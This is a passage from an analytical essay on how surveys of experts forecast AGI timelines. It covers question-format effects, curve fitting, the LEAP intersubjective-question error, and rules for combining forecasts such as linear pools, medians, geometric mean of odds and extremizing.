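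The gap between the formats is wider than the much-discussed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it doesn't explain that shift, because AI Impacts split respondents between the formats in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 dates, 34 years away, was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So comparisons over time are more reliable than any single date.

It is unclear why the formats give different results, but the numbers on the form are a likely cause. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest to respondents that the probability should still be below 100% at 40 years, and they may spread their answers across the list accordingly. The other format could instead produce earlier forecasts, because a respondent asked for the year when the chance reaches 10% could name one fairly soon, even if she would have given that same year only 3% had the form proposed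 it. A team could test the effect of the list by showing some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 40 and 80. If the fitted 50% dates were later in the second group, that would suggest the list influences the forecasts.

Format also affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked for years at given probabilities, as did the LEAP question behind the 2050 date for AGI, so the closest equivalent from AI Impacts' 2023 survey is 2040, not the better-known 2047. AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave 2061, compared with Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Some of that difference could be due to the half of the AI Impacts sample that was asked for probabilities at given years, in addition to the stricter definition and the different respondents.

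Respondents also make obvious mistakes. In 2023, 196 people gave impossible curves, in which the probability fell over time, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Other people entered a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues coded "never" as 100 million years, and the results didn't depend on that choice. An online form could catch the first two mistakes by drawing the curve as the respondent types.

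### Do experts always put AGI 15–25 years away?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that just over a third placed it 15 to 25 years in the future. This is the origin of a well-known objection to expert surveys, that experts always choose that range because it is soon enough to be interesting but distant enough to spare them embarrassment. "Always" greatly exaggerates the finding. The dataset is also small for a span of six decades, and it includes only published predictions, which people who expected nothing for a century had little reason to make.

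Later surveys allow a better test, because they ask people who didn't volunteer a prediction. If experts always placed AGI the same number of years away, the expected date would get a year later every year. AI Impacts' HLMI date moved earlier instead. It was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in December 2024, so the distance shrank by 27 years in eight years. The two latest figures fall within the window, but so far they look like part of a steep decline passing through it.

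The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities results make the claim that experts habitually say "about twenty years" look even weaker. In 2023, the same population put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other, so whether their answers fit the claim depended on how the question was asked. Those asked about the automation of every occupation said 93 years. A psychological habit should have produced similar answers despite the changes in wording.

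### Figures on the form, written reasons and discussion

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The most extreme example in this field comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would wipe out humanity. The median estimate was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds of one in some number, with the odds of rare events such as lightning strikes as examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may partly protect them, but they treat the size of framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own aggregate forecasts.

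For each question, the institute gives LEAP panellists past data where it has any, so that they don't have to guess at the present before forecasting the future, but the data may be wrong. Panellists forecasting the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist saw a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the institute now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. If panellists had reasoned that usage would grow ninefold, the newer baseline would have led them to 37%. If they had estimated the 2030 share directly, at about a fifth of work hours, their forecast would still have been 18%. The published medians are compatible with both ways of reasoning.

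Written reasons can help to tell these cases apart. Readers can use them to see which considerations drive high and low forecasts, and to catch people who have misunderstood the question. LEAP asks for a rationale with every forecast, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words. Expert rationales averaged 92 words. Superforecasters wrote more, and 47% of their rationales exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The institute also turns written answers into new questions. In one wave it asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations, and in the next it asked them to forecast how many panellists would consider each common answer serious.

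Considered forecasts take longer to collect. Grace and colleagues estimate that their entire AI Impacts survey took a median of 16 minutes. For each LEAP survey of five or six questions, superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes and experts spent 44. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between many quick answers and fewer considered ones, which partly explains why AI Impacts has eight times as many experts as LEAP.

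Group discussion is another way to get more considered answers, but it can spread one persuasive person's mistake as well as good information. Shared mistakes make averaging less effective, because averaging works well when people's errors are partly independent and those in opposite directions cancel. Discussion also doesn't reliably produce agreement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters argued about their forecasts in teams. According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

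LEAP panellists forecast alone, but the institute publishes each wave's results and expects participants to compare their forecasts with other people's and adjust. The effect is similar to a slow, anonymous discussion. If answers to a repeated question converge, this may be partly because panellists have read the panel's earlier medians, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view separately.

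### Paying people to be right

AI Impacts paid participants $50 for taking part, whether or not they forecast carefully. LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy. The prizes depend on a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites earlier experiments in which people with this incentive made more accurate forecasts than people without it.

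All of this requires an outcome to score. A forecast of AGI by 2050 can't earn anyone an accuracy prize this decade, and a promise to pay later is a weak incentive. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 paid in 2040 is worth about $50 in 2026, even to a panellist who is certain that the institute will still exist.

One remedy is to ask the same forecasters both near-term and long-term questions. Some LEAP questions resolved at the end of 2025, and others run to 2040 or beyond. Once enough near-term questions have resolved, the institute can check whether the most accurate panellists differ from the rest in their long-term forecasts, though their accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones.

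The other remedy, intersubjective resolution by the panel, lets the institute offer a reward on questions that no outside fact will settle, such as whether progress was fast overall. Its 2026 AGI question works on the same principle. The method depends on the panel still existing when a question is due to be resolved. The institute has committed to at least three years of surveys from June 2025, or until mid-2028. A question about what panellists will say at the end of 2030 needs the panel to last two and a half years beyond that, and the AGI question may need it to last until 2099.

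### The question about rapid progress

The best-known intersubjective question comes from LEAP's first wave. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for reality. On average, experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute at first misreported the 23% as a probability.

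*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows that the institute treated three different quantities as one. The main text of the report gave the probability that progress will be rapid. A footnote described the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". On the form, panellists estimated the share of panellists who would choose it. Bouchard, who noticed the problem first, compares this to an election forecast in which 55% of the vote for Joe Biden may correspond to an 80% or 90% chance that he wins.

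Numbers make the difference plain. Let *p* be a respondent's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel she expects to say "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects to say so if it isn't. The share she should expect on average is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel will report it if it happens and 20% will report it even if it doesn't. The share of the panel she expects to report rapid progress is therefore 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361, or about 36%.

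Whether she should write down 36% depends on how her answer is scored. Under squared error, the penalty is the square of the distance between her answer and the true share, so her best answer is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability, which is 36%. Under absolute error, the penalty is the distance itself, so her best answer is the median, which is 20% because she thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%. The table gives her expected penalty, in squared percentage points for squared error and percentage points for absolute error.

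| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36% | 868 | 24.7 |

Her actual belief about rapid progress, 23%, is the best answer under neither rule. LEAP uses squared error, so she should say 36%. (titotal reaches 35% by imagining a panel of 57 people, 49 of whom would say "rapid" in one case and 13 in the other. Those counts don't match the percentages: 90% and 20% of 57 are about 51 and 11 people, which gives an average of 20.6 people, or 36%.)

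The same calculation can recover a respondent's own probability from her answer. If a respondent with the same view of the panel answers 23%, her own probability of rapid progress is (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. If she expects only 10% of the panel to say "rapid" wrongly, it is (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 16%. The published figure could therefore reflect very different beliefs about AI, depending on how accurate panellists expect one another to be.

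Under squared error, the best forecast of the share equals the respondent's probability when everyone will agree about what happened. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Bouchard imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard reasons that anyone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. That is correct under absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%, the respondent's probability, because *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Intersubjective resolution with squared error therefore works well for questions like this one, but a panel will split on whether progress has been "rapid".

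Probably few panellists did any of this arithmetic. The question, with its three scenarios, ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. titotal notes that one panellist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted to misreading it, and that the institute's own researchers had confused the versions when they wrote up the results. The 23% probably combines answers to different questions. The rationales might show what share of panellists answered each one, if enough of them wrote down whether they were thinking about AI or about their colleagues.

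#### Was "slow" slow enough?

Bouchard's first complaint is that the "slow" scenario for 2030 describes an AI that is too capable, which would be a problem even if the question had asked for probabilities. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, books a family holiday as well as a good travel agent, and makes songs that match a major label's. Household robots load dishwashers in some homes, with occasional human help. Bouchard calls this AGI or nearly AGI, and argues that the lowest of the three options should have described a future with little progress. Labelling so capable an AI "slow" and making it the lowest option could anchor respondents to high expectations.

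Part of Bouchard's evidence is that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until mid-2032. This is suggestive at best, because the Metaculus question has many requirements that the scenario lacks, and the scenario's robots are slow and need a predictable room. One of the report's authors replied under Bouchard's post that respondents had to choose the best match, so any slower future counts as "slow". More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

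That last remark somewhat supports Bouchard's case. If respondents disagree about what AI can do today, a question that combines present ability with future progress will mix that disagreement with their disagreement about progress. Under the "best match" rule, respondents know where to put a stagnant future, but the label may still have influenced how likely they thought such a future was. To measure the effect, the institute would have to give random halves of the panel different versions, as AI Impacts does with its formats. The institute says it is running framing tests within LEAP.

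#### The institute's reasons and the rewording

The institute told titotal that it asked for predictions about the panel, rather than the probability of rapid progress, because those predictions can be scored. In 2030, people may still disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score the probabilities or learn from them which groups forecast well. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the institute trusts the panel more than any single member. If Bob is stubborn and will call progress rapid whatever happens, it's more useful to ask him what his colleagues will say and reward him for getting it right.

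titotal accepts the need for some questions that the institute can score, but doubts that one number can separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A respondent who answers 50% might think rapid progress an even bet and the panel infallible. Another might think the panel will choose at random.

By December 2, 2025, about three weeks after publication, the institute had corrected the wording in its report and its online announcement. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the overall results, because several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings. titotal agrees that the other findings stand. But only a few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and readers who want to know whether experts expect a transformation by 2030 will look first at the 23% figure.

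The rewording that titotal proposes splits the question into parts:

- What probability do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the probability that each of these will be the panel's most common answer in 2030?
- If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (And the same for the other two.)

The first part can't earn a prize, but it tells readers what they wanted to know about the forecaster's beliefs. The second is easy to score because the panel's most common answer will be recorded. The third seems harder to score than titotal thinks, because it applies only if progress turns out to be rapid "by your estimation". The institute would have to ask each forecaster in 2030 whether progress had been rapid, and anyone whose forecast looked bad could avoid the penalty by saying no.

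## Combining many forecasts into one

To get a single date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from its 2023 survey, AI Impacts drew a full probability curve for each respondent and then merged the curves. The choice of curve family makes little difference to the result. The merging rule changes the 50% date for HLMI only slightly, but it moves the 80% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) by centuries.

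### Drawing a curve through three answers

In the gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers, the density *t* years after the survey is proportional to

*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/θ),

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, the software chose the *k* and θ that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the three probabilities on the form and the probabilities on the curve.

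In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at 5, 20 and 50 years.

It fits other answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can usually pass through only two points out of three. Suppose a respondent thinks AI will either succeed soon or hit a serious obstacle, and answers 10, 20 and 200 years. A gamma curve through the 10-year and 20-year points reaches 90% after about 35 years and is practically at 100% long before 200. Adamczewski found real cases like this. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve showed more than 99.9%, which raises the odds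 several hundred times. Squared error lets this happen because it treats a step from 90% to 99.9% as no bigger than a step from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski prefers to minimise the log loss,

−Σ [*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)],

where *p* is the respondent's probability and *q* is the curve's. This penalty grows quickly when the curve approaches certainty and the respondent doesn't. He also tried a family of curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly.

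Neither change moved the merged curve much, and the raw answers suggest the same. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the mean probability of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years, and the published curve for that question format crosses it at 34 years.

Fitting a gamma curve also requires assumptions about the distant future, which the three answers may not cover. The curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view of someone who sees a 30% chance that machines will never do every task. If HLMI hasn't arrived after many decades, its yearly chance of arrival settles near 1/θ, or about 6% for the curve above. Someone who would take a century of failure as a sign of a fundamental obstacle would expect that chance to fall towards zero.

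In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced answers of "never" with the highest number that any other respondent gave. In 2023, they used 100 million years instead. This had little effect on the merged curve, because a date that distant adds almost nothing to the average probability in any year on the chart.

Data cleaning can shift a forecast date as much as a small change of opinion can. AI Impacts first reported 2059 as the HLMI date from its 2022 survey, the figure Portfolio gives. Grace and colleagues note that small changes to the code and the cleaning later moved it to 2060. This one-year shift is as large as the change in the HLMI date between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

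### The combining rules

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 5%, 30% and 80% that AGI will arrive by 2040. Different rules for combining these forecasts give results from 20% to 38%.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* | 38% |
| Median | The middle value | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), where *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) | 31% |
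| The same, extremized | *o*^*a*, here with *a* = 1.5 | 23% |
| Weighted linear pool | *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1 | 20% with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80% is 4 to 1, or 4. The other two forecasters' odds are 0.053 and 0.429. The product of all three is 0.090, and its cube root, 0.449, is the combined odds. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, in this case 0.449 / 1.449 = 31%. Extremizing raises the combined odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, the odds become 0.449^1.5 = 0.300 and the probability becomes 0.300 / 1.300 = 23%.

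All these rules combine probabilities for one year. Repeating the calculation for every year produces a full curve. Quantile averaging instead fixes a probability and combines dates. If Qᵢ(*p*) is the date by which forecaster *i* gives a probability of *p*, the combined date is

Q(*p*) = [Q₁(*p*) + Q₂(*p*) + … + Qₙ(*p*)] / *n*.

Forecasters with 50% dates of 2030, 2040 and 2090 would therefore have a combined 50% date of 2053.

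Taking the median of forecasters' dates usually produces the same curve as taking the median of their probabilities. Adamczewski suspects that this is a theorem but hadn't found a proof. There is a short proof for an odd number of forecasters. The median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the forecasters give at least 50% by 2050. Those are the forecasters whose 50% date is 2050 or earlier, so they are a majority exactly when the median 50% date is 2050 or earlier. The same argument works for any year and any probability. With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the average of the two middle values, and the two curves can differ. They barely differ in a survey of 1,714 people, because the two middle values are nearly identical, but with two forecasters the median of probabilities is the linear pool and the median of dates is quantile averaging.

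### Choosing between the mean, the median and the odds

The linear pool is the natural choice for someone who thinks that one of the forecasters is right about AI progress but can't tell which. If each of the three is equally likely to be right, the probability of AGI by 2040 is the average of their forecasts, 38%. The pool's squared error is also never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. If AGI arrives by 2040, the three forecasters' squared errors are 0.90, 0.49 and 0.04, with an average of 0.48, while the pool's error is 0.38. If it doesn't, the average is 0.24 and the pool's error is 0.15.

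A drawback of the linear pool is that very confident forecasts hardly change its result. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 10%. The lower forecast differs by a factor of ten, yet the linear pool gives 5.5% for the first pair and 5.05% for the second. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. This larger change is right if the person who says 0.1% has good reason to be so sure, but harmful if that person is overconfident.

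The geometric mean of odds is also more consistent when new evidence arrives. Suppose all three forecasters learn something that doubles the odds of AGI by 2040, and each updates correctly. Their probabilities become 9.5%, 46% and 89%, with a mean of 48%. But doubling the odds of their earlier mean, 38%, gives 55%. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 47% whether the update comes before or after the forecasts are combined. This is a reason to use the geometric mean of odds for a combined forecast that will be updated as news comes in.

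However, the geometric mean of odds often fails on survey data. A single answer of 0% makes the combined probability 0%, a single answer of 100% makes it 100%, and both together make it undefined. Such answers are common. At least 15% of the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years said 0% for HLMI within ten years, and the median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%. Fitted curves make the problem worse, because in nearly every year many of them come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly that. The rounding also favors high probabilities. Computers can store 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to 1, so forecasters who are nearly certain that AI will have arrived get an unintended advantage over those who are nearly certain that it won't have.

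A common fix is winsorizing, which replaces every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the linear pool for this survey if all probabilities are winsorized to between 10% and 90%. He considers that an extreme correction, and points out that the survey asked half of the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates. Milder limits produce very different curves, so the result depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of limits.

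The geometric mean of odds can work with a smaller set of forecasts. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a set of individual AGI forecasts and combined them this way. He got a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with a median of 2043, and described these results as "pretty similar" to those of the aggregation he was comparing them with. The combining rule matters less when no forecaster is nearly certain and their curves overlap.

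Unlike the geometric mean of odds, the median can respond too little to extreme forecasts. In the three-person example, replacing the forecast of 5% with 0.1% lowers the geometric mean of odds from 31% to 11% and the linear pool from 38% to 37%, but leaves the median at 30%. The median is therefore robust to typing errors and wild overconfidence, but also insensitive to a minority with good information. In the XPT, the group's median did better than the typical individual, which gives some support for using the median as a simple default but doesn't show that it beats the other rules.

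Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how much the rule can matter. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, combines the answers with equal weight and takes the median. His other two curves follow the method of Grace and colleagues. (His rerun puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| Event | Rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
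| HLMI | Linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from using the linear pool. If a fifth of respondents give a probability near zero for centuries, the average can't reach 80% until those people's curves start to rise. The median reaches 80% once half of the respondents' curves do. By 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, so the median is well above 80%. Using the median is also why the combined curve reaches 80% seven years before the HLMI curve does, even though half of the combined curve's answers come from the question with much later dates.

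On every milestone that Adamczewski checked, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it. This is because a few people with very early forecasts raise the mean in the early years, and a few with very late forecasts lower it in the later years. The median curve is therefore narrower and suggests more certainty, although both curves come from the same answers. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether dates or probabilities are combined.

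His combined date of 2073 also depends on giving the two questions equal weight. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so merging all the answers in their original proportions would give an earlier date. He argues that a single figure is needed because readers given two dates pick one. Of seven recent articles that cited either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. His complaint is fair, but a date that neither group of respondents gave is a poor remedy. Reporting a range, which he also recommends, is a better one.

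AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code, whose settings are easy to change, for later surveys. It is therefore worth checking that the 2042 date from the December 2024 survey and the 2047 date from the year before come from the same rule for combining forecasts before comparing them. This check matters even more for the 10% and 90% dates, because the choice between mean and median affects them most.

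### Extremizing and shared evidence

The case for extremizing is that each forecaster lacks some of the evidence the others have. If three forecasters start from even odds on a milestone, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that favours it by 3 to 1, each will report 75%. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the ratios and get odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. The linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 75%, because no forecaster has seen all the evidence. Raising the combined odds to the power 3 gives 96%.

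Now suppose that all three had based their 75% on the same report. The combined forecast should then also be 75%. The correct power lies between 1, when all the forecasters have the same evidence, and the number of forecasters, when they share none. You can't tell from the forecasts alone how much evidence they share.

Researchers at the Good Judgment Project, which ran the winning team in the US intelligence tournament, found that extremizing (raising the odds of the combined forecast to a power above 1) improved accuracy on geopolitical questions. They could choose the power that worked best because they had hundreds of questions that resolved within months. AGI forecasters have no such record for choosing a power. They also share much of their evidence, including METR's time horizons and one another's published forecasts, so a power of 1.5 might count the same trend several times.

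Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when forecasters don't start at 50%. Suppose the three forecasters start at 10% instead, and each again finds separate evidence of 3 to 1, which raises their forecasts to 25%. All the evidence together would raise the odds from 1/9 to 3, or 75%. But extremizing with a power of 3 pushes 25% away from 50%, down to about 4%. The analyst should instead push the forecast away from the probability the forecasters started with, but nobody agrees on what that probability is for AGI by a given year.

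Extremizing a whole curve leaves its 50% date unchanged, because odds of 1 stay at 1 when raised to any power. Probabilities below 50% fall and those above it rise, which brings the quartiles closer together. The LEAP experts' conditional dates for 25%, 50% and 75% are 2039, 2050 and 2065. If the curve rises evenly between those points, extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 moves the quartiles to about 2042 and 2061, and the gap between them shrinks from 26 years to 18. This extra confidence has no basis unless the analyst can show that the panellists hold separate evidence.

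### How a rule can manufacture agreement

Ana thinks AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, with every date in that span equally likely. Ben has the same kind of flat forecast for 2050 to 2070. Quantile averaging adds their dates at each probability and halves the sum:

Q(*p*) = [(2028 + 4*p*) + (2050 + 20*p*)] / 2 = 2039 + 12*p*.

The combined forecast is flat from 2039 to 2051. Ana gives that span no probability, and Ben gives it 5%, all between 2050 and 2051.

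| | Ana | Ben | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% by | 2028 | 2052 | 2029 | 2040 |
| 50% by | 2030 | 2060 | Anywhere from 2032 to 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% by | 2032 | 2068 | 2066 | 2050 |
| Chance of arrival in 2039–2051 | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The linear pool keeps two separate humps, each with half of the probability, so a reader can see that the forecasters disagree. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15.6 years, compared with 3.5 for quantile averaging. The linear pool's spread is larger because it includes the distance between the forecasts as well as the uncertainty within each one. Quantile averaging only averages the uncertainty within each forecast, so moving Ben's whole forecast a century later would make the combined forecast later but no wider.

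If two people measure the same trend with some random error, and one extrapolates it to 2035 and the other to 2039, the truth may well lie in between, so a narrow forecast around 2037 is sensible. Ana and Ben are more likely to disagree about how AI works. For instance, Ana may think that current methods are enough, while Ben expects to wait for a breakthrough. If one of them is right, 2045, which lies between their forecasts, is among the least likely dates. An analyst should ask for their reasons before choosing a rule for combining their forecasts.

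The linear pool's 50% date is unstable when the pooled forecast has two humps. With Ana's weight at 50%, the curve stays at exactly 50% from 2032 to 2050, so the 50% date is 2032 if her weight rises to 51% and 2050 if it falls to 49%. That difference of two percentage points moves the date by 18 years but barely changes the curve. Publishing the whole curve, or at least the 20% and 80% dates, avoids giving one unstable number too much importance.

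Adamczewski found something similar in real data. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted probabilities of FAOL form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a mean in the middle describes few of the researchers. The researchers also disagree about HLMI, but their forecasts don't split as clearly into two groups. To show the disagreement, Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves around the combined one. In his curve for both questions together, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

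AI Impacts' own charts have a different band, a 95% confidence interval for the average curve. It shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers. Quadrupling the number of respondents makes the band about half as wide, even if they disagree as much as before. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower band in 2023 comes from the larger sample, "not respondents' predictions converging". A reader who mistakes the band for the range of expert opinion will think that researchers agree far more than they do.

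Quantile averaging is particularly risky when some forecasters say "never". Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Three answers coded as 100 million years, out of fewer than 400, would be enough to produce a mean that large. To combine dates, a survey team has to use the median or find another way to handle answers without an upper limit.

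### Giving better forecasters more weight

An analyst who knows the forecasters' track records can give more weight to those who have done well. In the example of 5%, 30% and 80%, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a combined forecast of 20%, and reversing the weights gives 58%. The choice of weights can therefore matter much more than the choice between a mean and a median.

The statistician Roger Cooke devised the best-known procedure for setting the weights. Experts answer a set of test questions to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each question they name a value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, another with a 50% chance and another with a 95% chance. The analyst then calculates two scores. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score *I* is higher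 for narrower ranges, so an expert can't earn a high weight just by giving ranges wide enough to include everything. The weight is

*w*ᵢ proportional to *C*ᵢ × *I*ᵢ if *C*ᵢ is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is a minimum level of calibration that the analyst chooses. The combined forecast is a linear pool with these weights.

If a calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below the expert's 5% value, nine between the 5% and 50% values, nine between the 50% and 95% values, and one above the 95% value. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 has a calibration score of about 0.97. An expert with counts of 6, 5, 4 and 5 has given ranges that are much too narrow, and scores about 0.00001. Almost any cutoff α would exclude the second expert, regardless of their publication record.

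Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, review ways of finding skilled forecasters. They report evidence that the skill of the people in a group may affect accuracy more than the rule that combines their answers. Their preferred approach, for an organiser with enough resources, is to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. If so, someone planning an AI survey would do better to spend money on finding good forecasters than on refining the rule. But the evidence comes largely from questions that resolve quickly.

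The least accurate forecaster in a group can still improve the combined forecast. Suppose two forecasters put a milestone in 2040, a third says 2055, and it happens in 2046. The third forecaster has the largest error, at nine years, but including that forecast moves the group's average from 2040 to 2045, which cuts its error from six years to one. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed contribution scores to capture this effect. As Atanasov and Himmelstein describe them, these scores measure how much the combined forecast gets better or worse when a person's answers are included.

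When outcomes are too far in the future to check, analysts can score people by how close they are to the group's consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein include such scores among the signals of skill, and over many questions the scores may well identify sensible forecasters. But using them as weights for a single question about AGI would make the group appear to agree more than it does. In the three-person example, the mean is 38%, so the person who says 30% would get most of the weight, and the people who say 5% and 80% would get almost none.

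#### Metaculus's weights

Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, since older ones may predate important news. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from 1 (the oldest) to *N* (the newest). The weight of forecast number *n* is proportional to e^√*n*. On yes-or-no questions, the community forecast is the weighted median of the probabilities. On questions about dates, such as the two on AGI, it is a weighted average of everyone's curves, or a linear pool.

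These weights fall quickly with age. If 1,600 people have forecast, the newest 55 forecasts have about half the total weight, and the oldest 1,000 together have less than a thousandth. With *N* forecasters, it takes roughly √*N* new or revised forecasts to change the result substantially, so the combined forecast can reflect news within days even on an old question.

The drawback is that a published date often reflects a small and changing group. A forecaster who thought carefully about AGI two years ago and still holds the same view has almost no influence unless they return to the site and confirm the forecast. When a new model comes out, the people most impressed by it may be the ones who log in. If 55 of them did, they could move the community's date by years even though the other 1,545 forecasters hadn't changed their minds.

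### From LEAP's conditional dates to one forecast

The LEAP result needs a different kind of combination, because each panellist answered two questions about AGI. If G(*t*) is the conditional curve from the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the overall curve before 2100 is

F(*t*) = 0.8 × G(*t*).

The overall probability reaches 50% when G reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between G's values in 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between those dates puts the overall 50% date at around 2057. A gamma curve that roughly fits the three conditional dates gives nearly the same answer.

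The conversion widens the uncertainty more than it shifts the median. The overall probability reaches 25% when G reaches 31%, in about 2042. It reaches 75% when G reaches 94%, around 2090 if G climbs evenly from 2065 to the end of the century. The gap between the quartiles grows from 26 years to nearly 50. Superforecasters also gave 80% but had a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is 40%.

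All of this treats the medians as if they came from one person, but the median forecaster may be a different person on each question. An example with three invented forecasters shows how far off the result can be.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | If so, by 2050 | Overall, by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Dev | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Erin | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

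Multiplying the medians of the two answers gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, twice the median of the panellists' overall forecasts. The product can also be too low. If Carla's conditional answer were 90%, Dev's 20% and Erin's 50%, the two published medians would not change, but the overall forecasts would be 72%, 8% and 48%, with a median of 48%. Readers who have only the medians can't tell which panel produced them. Dev has no overall 50% date this century, because his overall probability never gets above 40%.

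Medians can fail more obviously when a question has several possible answers. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different scenario out of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and 10% to each of the others. The median is 10% for every scenario, so the three medians add up to only 30%. Means always add up to 100%, which is a good reason for the institute to report them for its scale of social impact, even though it reports medians for AGI.

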